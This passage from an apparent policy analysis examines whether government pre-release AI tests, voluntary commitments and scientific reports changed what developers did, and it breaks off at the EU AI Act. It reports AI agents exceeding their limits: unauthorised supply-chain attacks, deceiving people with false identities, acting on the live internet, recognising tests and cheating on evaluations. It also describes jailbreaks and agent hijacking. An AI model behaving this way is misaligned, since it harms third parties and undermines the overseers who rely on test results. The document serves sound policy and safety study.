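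Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. Private companies run many of the plants the IAEA visits. The agency makes its agreements with governments, which then require the companies to admit inspectors. ICAO also works through governments, and many airlines are private too. A more serious difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige its five nuclear-armed members to accept inspections, though all have agreed to some. An AI agency would most need inspection rights in the United States and China, which produce the most capable models, but its rights would be weakest there if those countries claimed a similar exemption.

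Speed is a problem for any body that examines one product at a time, especially one that needs consensus. A Basel review takes a year and a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven, whereas the American executive order of June 2026 allows at most 30 days of early access to a new model. A panel like the IPCC couldn't advise on a particular release in time. It could work on questions that stay relevant after a model is replaced, such as whether a type of test predicts real harm. But it would depend on published research, as the UN's AI panel and the International AI Safety Report do, and developers keep much of the evidence private.

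ICAO keeps pace with air traffic by auditing national aviation regulators rather than inspecting every flight. An AI body could similarly audit the testing procedures of developers or national regulators every year or two, and leave them to check individual releases. It would need governments or large customers willing to refuse models from developers that failed the audit. It could also miss a dangerous model that had passed through sound procedures, as a Basel review can miss a failing bank in a country with compliant rules.

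## What developers did with the results of government pre-release tests

AISI and CAISI, unlike ICAO, do the detailed checking themselves, one AI model at a time. The developer then decides what to do about the results.

### How a test runs

Testing begins with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one with both institutes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The developer then chooses what to hand over. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, internal policies, versions of models with some protections removed, and monitoring models whose intermediate reasoning the testers could read. Tests on an unprotected version show what the model can do, but not what a user could get out of the protected version, so a worrying result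 leaves open how much danger the public faces.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the tests. Staff use automated question sets, tasks in which a model has to reach a hidden target in a computer system, and attempts by human experts to misuse the model. They also run trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI planned to test in tiers, moving to a more expensive tier only if the cheaper tests found something worrying.

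| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Automated tests across many risks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some work by outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full attack by experts, sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

Running all three tiers of tests in sequence would take well over a month, so the most thorough tests might not fit into the 30 days of early access that American policy allows. Testers would then have to rely more on the quick automated tests, which AISI warned have low accuracy and may miss a model's strongest abilities.

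AISI then reports its findings to the developer, such as attacks that got past the safeguards. It doesn't give the model a pass or fail grade, because it considered the science too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. It hoped eventually to define in advance which results should trigger action. Until it does, nobody can show that a developer released a model that had failed a government test.

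Publishing the results is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. AISI puts summaries of some tests on its website, but the American centre reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026.

### The joint tests of 2024 and the repairs of 2025

The British and American institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024. AISI dates their report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November and their report on OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. Anthropic had released its model four weeks before the report, and OpenAI about two weeks before. The American testers used publicly known methods to get around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The reports described the models' abilities and weaknesses and recorded no change by either developer. They showed that companies would let governments test a model before release, but not that the testing affected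 what the companies did.

The first detailed accounts of repairs came in 2025. In July, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet.

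This case does well on the three tests for a claim of influence. The finding came before the repair, and OpenAI clearly had it. The company would probably not have found the problem soon on its own, since even the specialists who discovered the flaws didn't realize at first that they mattered. But the repair didn't change a release. CAISI's early access helped it learn how the system worked, but OpenAI says the attack itself came after the product was on the market. The repair also took only one day. In the decision rule from the theory section, that puts D close to zero, so a developer would make the repair even if it bore only a small share of the harm.

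AISI's work with OpenAI that year came closer to altering a release. Its staff tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and the then-unreleased GPT-5, met weekly with OpenAI's staff, and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. TMCnet describes the resulting changes as updates to policy enforcement, engineering adjustments and retraining of models. Retraining takes more effort than adjusting a filter, so at least some of these changes were more than token. It is unclear how many of them preceded GPT-5's release.

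Anthropic gave a similar account in the same month as OpenAI. It said government testers had found ways to get harmful requests past its classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. One of these methods led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

By December 2025, testers at Britain's AISI needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes on an earlier generation of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The increase is consistent with testing leading to stronger safeguards, but developers were also working on safeguards for their own reasons, and the figure can't separate the two. According to the same announcement,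 every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so a developer that waited for a clean result could not have released any of the tested models.

### What the 2026 tests found

In 2026 AISI published more about what models could do than about faults a developer could repair. In the spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did slightly better on expert-level cyber tasks, averaging 71.4% against Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. In its summaries of these tests, AISI doesn't connect the scores to any change in a release. A developer can't patch a high score as it can a flaw, so it can only add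 safeguards, limit who gets the model, or delay the release.

In late July, AISI tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could break into simulated networks. It unexpectedly found agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, with 19 cases in 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software it relies on. The model opened an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

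OpenAI responded that only two of the 19 actions involved its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that, for the test, AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) named Mythos 5 as the other model.

The documented changes after this finding were to AISI's own procedures. According to IT Brief UK, it tightened internet access during cyber tests, added monitoring to stop forbidden actions as they happen, and began reviewing its test designs so that containment wouldn't depend on how a model behaves. AISI had helped create the problem it found, which may make its findings easier for a developer to dispute.

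AISI then used what it had learned about such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. The test took place in a simulation with the cyber filters off. In 29.2% of its runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that the testers had not authorised, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra deceived the simulated developers with false identities it had created. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still did this occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

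OpenAI gave a more favourable picture in its system card, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour more closely matched what its developers intended, and as better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from the company's own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be correct, because a model may misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often in situations that testers built to tempt it.

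Astra is the most useful of the 2026 cases for judging influence, because the outside finding was unwelcome and OpenAI released the model anyway. AISI did not publish its own account until 28 September, but it had tested the model before release, so OpenAI probably knew the result when it decided. OpenAI still had a reasonable case for going ahead, since AISI noted that the company's standard safeguards, which were off during the test, are designed to block this behaviour. AISI also said that monitoring and isolation might be needed, and OpenAI announced in its system card that it was broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. This match suggests that AISI may have influenced the safeguards, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the release's cyber safeguards to the company's own investigation, which had already put Astra in its "critical" category for cyber risk.

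The December result for GPT-6.2 Astra had a clearer effect on government advice than on the model. AISI spent five months building the test, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for about three months, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. According to Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error started both models further inside the simulated network than AISI intended. The test therefore shows less about whether they could have broken in from outside.

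Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. It advised them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to TRT Haber. The finding gave defenders a reason to act while the model stayed on sale. That may be the more practical response when a rival's model will soon have the same capability, but it doesn't change the developer's decision.

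### Models that recognise tests

A developer or government that acts on a test result assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. Rost warns that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's internal files and training records doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI acknowledged that the problem limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show, and AISI called it the main limitation of its own Astra result.

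In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without having the ability being tested.

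It isn't clear whether the error makes the measured attack rate too high or too low. A model might behave well because it knows someone is watching, or attack more freely because it has worked out that nobody will get hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. If it attacked in 10% of the runs it took to be real and 48.4% of the others, the average would be the 29.2% that AISI reported. Swapping the two rates gives the same average, so the published figure alone would fit a rate in real use of either 10% or 48.4%.

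AISI's staff read the transcripts to narrow this down, but concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The figure may be too high. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sometimes justified an attack by claiming that it wasn't dangerous, which a model might well think if it believed the targets were fake. But the agents in the July incident acted on the real internet, although AISI couldn't tell how far Mythos 5 had understood that the people it approached were real.

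The uncertainty lets developers attribute bad results to an artificial setting, and lets sceptical outsiders attribute good ones to a model behaving better than usual during the test. For example, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of Astra's apparent improvements may be warning signs. In the decision rule, discounting results in either way reduces how much a test changes q, the estimated chance of a serious flaw.

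### Whether a government test has held back a release

The table lists the documented cases. As before, the lowest grade of change is an altered safeguard and the highest is a refused or withdrawn release.

| Model | Tester | Date | Finding | What changed | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | Published November 2024 | Testers got round built-in safeguards in most cases | No reported change | The two institutes |
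| o1 | UK and US institutes | Published December 2024 | Somewhat stronger on cyber tasks than earlier models | No reported change | The two institutes |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | July 2025, after release | Two flaws that together allowed a takeover of the session | Safeguards | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | Safeguards | OpenAI, as TMCnet summarised it |
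| Claude models | UK and US institutes | 2025 | Ways past the classifiers | Safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Spring 2026 | Large improvement on multi-step attacks | No reported change | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Spring 2026 | Completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts | No reported change | Digital Watch |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | July 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet | AISI's test procedures | AISI and OpenAI |
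| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Before release in September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | No change that OpenAI credits to AISI | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Published December 2026 | Solved AISI's hardest test in all 12 attempts | Tighter safeguards in the public version, with no stated link to the test | TRT Haber |

None of these cases shows a developer delaying, narrowing or refusing a release because of a government test. Every change that a developer credited to a government tester falls in the lowest grade. The case closest to a higher grade is the American export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline in 2026, but the government imposed that decision, and the tests seem to have played little part in it.

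The lack of a known case in which a government test delayed a release is weak evidence if nobody would have reported one. A company that postponed a model after a private warning from AISI could announce a later date without giving the reason, or might never have announced a date. But developers have a reason to credit government testers, and they have readily done so for smaller fixes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a further reason, because in November 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for regulators who could block a release. A case in which a government test had held back one of Anthropic's own models would have helped his argument. When he described the company's delays that month, he gave a different explanation.

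### Large decisions that developers credited to themselves

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. AISI published its findings about unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Punto Informatico wrote that OpenAI had suspended the new model for precisely this reason.

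The timing is weak evidence that AISI's result led to the halt. The published result concerned an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had probably known about it for weeks. OpenAI also had plenty of evidence from its own incidents. In July its agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The week before the halt, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government statistics portal. AISI's finding may have made OpenAI's researchers look harder for the same fault in the next model, but Punto Informatico offered no evidence of that, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on it.

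Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the highest grade because the public never received the model. In practice, it was closer to a delay, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

Anthropic announced several decisions on 30 November, and some headlines conflated them. The six-week delay applied to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of this stage for its next model from November to January. Barkha Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. It moved more than 100 additional employees to such work. The delay will probably push back the model's release, but it isn't itself a deployment decision.

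Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need. The passage, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, credits the finding to the company and mentions no government tester. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing. The pause changed the timing of release, and the limit on employees is closest to a narrowing of the audience.

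These decisions were costly for Anthropic, which had listed its shares on 19 November. Barkha Mathur notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could use up much of a lead. The decisions may also have served Anthropic's interests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented them as first steps towards the laws it proposed, and a company is more persuasive in asking for rules that would also bind its rivals when it has visibly made sacrifices itself.

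Outsiders could still have contributed to the finding that Anthropic called its own. Independent evaluators were working inside the company by then. In February 2026 AISI had also published an automated method for getting past the defenses of the best-protected AI systems, and reading it might well have led a developer to raise its standard for classifiers. No public document connects that research to the November pause.

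### Two readings of the record

One reading of this record is that government tests lead developers to repair faults, and that the public hears about a few of the repairs months later. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that this happens. The tests also cover safeguards whose repair wouldn't show in a release date. In July 2026, AISI described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Repairing those monitors would protect against a misbehaving model before any customer saw it. Developers may also strengthen a model because they know AISI will attack it.

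The other reading is that the tests only confirm releases that developers have already decided on. Developers made the repairs credited to the tests either as part of the launch or after it. When a test raised doubts about the model itself, as with GPT-6 Astra, the developer still released it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, argues that outside testing has become so normal that skipping it would be reckless, but that this doesn't give the tests "any teeth". Taking part also has commercial value. OpenAI listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits of working with the two institutes.

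AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public safeguards in order to measure the model's underlying ability. The tested and public versions would therefore have differed whatever the testers found, so the tighter safeguards on the public version don't show whether OpenAI responded to the test. A better comparison would be between the safeguards OpenAI planned before the test and those it shipped, but only OpenAI and perhaps AISI could make it.

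The two readings may each be right about different decisions. A one-day repair disrupts a developer far less than a six-week delay, so the record fits Downs and his colleagues' argument as applied to a body without penalties. The evidence for quiet repairs is fairly good, but the evidence that the tests never affect a release date is weaker because it rests mostly on the lack of reports that they do.

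Most of the evidence about how developers responded to test results comes from the developers themselves. AISI's reports to them are largely confidential, and the companies decide what goes into their own. Amodei acknowledged this about Anthropic's system cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Companies are more willing to describe a fault they fixed than one they left alone, so the published cases probably make developers seem to act on test findings more often than they do, even if many fixes were never announced.

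## What followed from joint tests, voluntary commitments and scientific reports

When AISI or CAISI finds a fault in a new model, the developer has to decide what to do about it. Governments have also organised joint tests, collected pledges from companies and commissioned scientific reports, but these don't require anyone to make a particular decision. Any influence they have probably comes more slowly, through the methods testers use, the policies companies publish and the laws legislators write.

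### The Network's joint exercises

| Date | Participants | Models | What they tested | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages | Small differences in method change the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; most other members took part | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber tasks | Automated grading makes mistakes, especially in languages with little training data |
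| July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Anonymous | Agents that might leak data, commit fraud or break into computers | Automated graders often disagree with people about what an agent did |

In the first exercise, three institutes tested the same model to see whether they would get the same result. They used public benchmarks that were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but that mattered little for this purpose. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on school mathematics differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes compared code and transcripts and found that the gap came from differences in how their software read the answers and how long it let the model reason.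 After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

In the reading comprehension test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, this model would need them only under the American test.

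The February exercise was larger, with members translating 6,000 prompts and running more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. Human experts found errors in the automated grades for several languages, including Telugu and Farsi, although the grades had looked similar across languages before the experts checked them. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network's report on the exercise, warned against treating the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

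In July the participants tested agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% for safety in English. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Models had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation, but the models, topics and amount of data differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The two models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. In the cyber tests, software faults affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so some of those failures may have been caused more by the test than by the agent.

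None of the Network's accounts describes a developer or government changing a decision because of these exercises, whose design made such changes unlikely. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were open-weight models that had already been released, so their developers could not recall them. In July the Network withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer later fixed a weakness. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) confirms that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

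The joint tests did change how the testers themselves worked. After their scores failed to match in November, the institutes agreed on common instructions and software before the February cyber tests, and reported that this saved time. The evidence that the mismatch influenced them is fairly strong, because they had found it themselves and gave it as a reason for the change. But the change was to how they ran tests, not to a decision about deployment.

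### Whether the United States withdrew

The record of these exercises partly supports the claim that the United States withdrew from joint testing. American staff helped lead the first exercise and helped analyse the cyber tests in the second, but AISI doesn't list them among the participants in the third. The American centre still stayed in the Network. NIST reports that the centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, five months after the third exercise, and planned to join further discussions, including at a summit in India.

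American aims also changed less than the Network's new name suggests. When the United States launched the Network in 2024 and became its first chair, it already hoped to avoid a patchwork of rules that might hamper innovation, according to NIST's launch fact sheet. The Network's work did narrow. In 2024 the members listed common ways of interpreting test results among their priorities, but their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, does not cover interpretation.

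The Network completed that document in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers tests that software can grade, and advises evaluators to:

- state why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure;
- avoid benchmarks on which every strong model scores highly;
- compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample;
- record each change they make to get better performance out of a model.

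The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or trials that measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Those methods matter most for the release decisions discussed so far. CAISI, for example, found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking it. The Network wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI, so it may affect what customers buy more than what developers release.

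*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) summarises a companion piece by the French institute, which says that evaluators with few resources should first ask which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. The three joint exercises were not designed to inform a specific decision.

### The promise made at Seoul

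Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In its framework, a company sets the thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policies, also commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

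The signatories also agreed to consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate". But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model exceeds them, so a finding by AISI triggers the promise only if the company accepts it. Shared thresholds could reduce that discretion, and 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

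By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The other eight of the 20 signatories had not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same count and includes all three Chinese companies among the eight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name only six signatories without frameworks, apparently because their list omits IBM and Samsung.

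Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit doesn't account for all twelve frameworks. The other nine came afterwards, and the public deadline probably prompted at least some of them.

Publishing a framework is easier than writing one that limits what the company can do. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, then took weighted averages.

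| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Best company | All the best parts combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | How much risk is acceptable, with measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
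| Governance | Who decides, who audits and what the public learns | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would score 54%. An unreasonable standard therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since other companies had already made many of the missing commitments.

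Companies had promised to hold back dangerous models, but most of their frameworks said only that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". It was often unclear who had the final say. Several frameworks measured risk against what competitors had already released. If each company allows itself as much risk as its rivals, they can all lower their standards without breaking their frameworks.

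These scores measure what the companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful one with a short framework. Rankings also depend heavily on the criteria. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that looked at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third.

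xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in the draft framework, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August. The order of events suggests that xAI changed the framework to fit the model, though it may have had other reasons.

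xAI wasn't an isolated case. The Midas Project (2025) concluded soon after the deadline that companies had fallen short of what they promised at Seoul. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to the Safety Report from that November, cited research on earlier voluntary pledges, which found that companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models from theft.

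### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by saying in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

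This is the problem in the last row of the theory section's worked example, where a developer delays only because a rule also holds its rivals back. Anthropic's pledge applied only to Anthropic, so it did not reduce D, what a developer loses by delaying.

The company also blamed the state of testing. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies ended. A pledge that depends on crossing a threshold has little effect if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

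The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that the pledge gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They came to prefer the more honest new version, but worried that other companies would weaken their own pledges without adopting the new risk reports that Anthropic promised in exchange.

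Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and says it built some of them because of the policy, including misuse classifiers developed to meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's account, but it describes a specific, dated product change, and most voluntary commitments can't be linked to one.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. So a company may hold back a model without having pledged to. It is impossible to tell from one case whether the old pledge would have led to an earlier or longer pause.

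In September 2026, between those two events, American developers signed a White House accord, also voluntary. Such an accord would lower D for every signatory if they all kept to it. But a developer that expects others to cheat has nearly the same reasons to cheat as before. Without a penalty, the only deterrent is the embarrassment of breaking a public promise.

### Reports that leave the decision to others

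Unlike the frameworks, which companies write themselves, the International AI Safety Report is written by scientists. Britain commissioned it and AISI provides its secretariat. The February 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Their task was to set out the evidence for policymakers. The 220-page report contains no specific policy recommendations, and its chair hoped instead that it would start serious conversations among policymakers (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

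The Safety Report makes no recommendations, which helps governments with different aims support it but makes its influence hard to detect. A government that reads it and does nothing hasn't departed from its advice. ICES, by contrast, recommends a specific catch in tonnes, so anyone can compare its advice with the limit that ministers set.

The report's 2026 edition says that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025, after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That edition can't have caused those decisions, because they came before it. The first edition, from January 2025, appeared early enough to have influenced them, but the companies also had their own test results to base them on.

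The report also has trouble keeping up with AI, as any panel like the IPCC would. The authors began publishing updates between editions in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report. An update can reach legislators while they are drafting a bill, even if it comes too late to affect a particular release.

The UN created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum for governments and others, in August 2025. The panel presents a yearly summary of research to the Dialogue, and neither has binding powers. The General Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, so the panel's annual report came too late to shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's AI safety law or Anthropic's February rewrite.

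The company frameworks have a clearer path into law. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, though it has an interest in presenting its policy as a model for legislators. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, so a promise that was once voluntary can become binding.

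The law might make future frameworks weaker, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. Stelling and her colleagues found plenty of vagueness before the law had much time to affect the frameworks. They also note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law's effect on deployment decisions will depend on whether regulators can reject a framework that commits a company to very little.

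### Methods first, or systems already in use?

Supporters of this slow work argue that governments need common methods and vocabulary before they can write enforceable rules. The 2024 exercise is good evidence for that argument. If three government institutes gave the same model three different scores, a developer threatened with a penalty could easily contest it. The European code already requires tests to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure, which testers can't ensure without agreed methods.

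But better measurement doesn't by itself lead to a rule. The Network had found the main causes of its mismatched scores by November 2024, but its members' 2026 guidance still left out how to interpret results. Uncertainty about methods can also become a reason to keep postponing a decision, especially for a government that doesn't want to make one.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the safety institutes look at the future dangers of frontier models and have no mandate over the systems that governments already use to make decisions about people. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

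The organisation Eticas audited a system that gave risk scores to 3.9 million children for the child-welfare service of one Latin American country. The auditors found that in practice the system mostly detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released.

The objection is partly overstated. AISI and CAISI do test models after release, and the Network's exercises covered Swahili, Telugu and Farsi as well as English. Eticas also makes its money from audits, so it would benefit if funders required them, as the paper recommends. But testing a general-purpose model in Swahili is very different from checking whether a welfare office in Nairobi treats families fairly, and the Network's published work doesn't cover the latter.

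The paper also describes a case where a technical finding helped stop a system. Civil-society groups in Buenos Aires challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives. The law allowed the city to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but experts appointed by the court found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on it. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. The groups might have won on legal grounds alone, but the experts had court-ordered access and reported to a court that could end the system's use.

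## European regulators with legal power to restrict AI products

In Buenos Aires, technical evidence helped end a system's use because it reached a court that could act on it. The European Union has given a regulator comparable power over AI models. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission says the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

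A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models but, unlike the maker of a new medicine, doesn't need approval before release. It can release the model and keep selling it unless the Commission intervenes.

### From a request to a recall

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Act sets out the enforcement steps in *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluations), *Article 93* (corrective measures) and *Article 101* (fines).

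| Step | Article | What triggers it | What it means for the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
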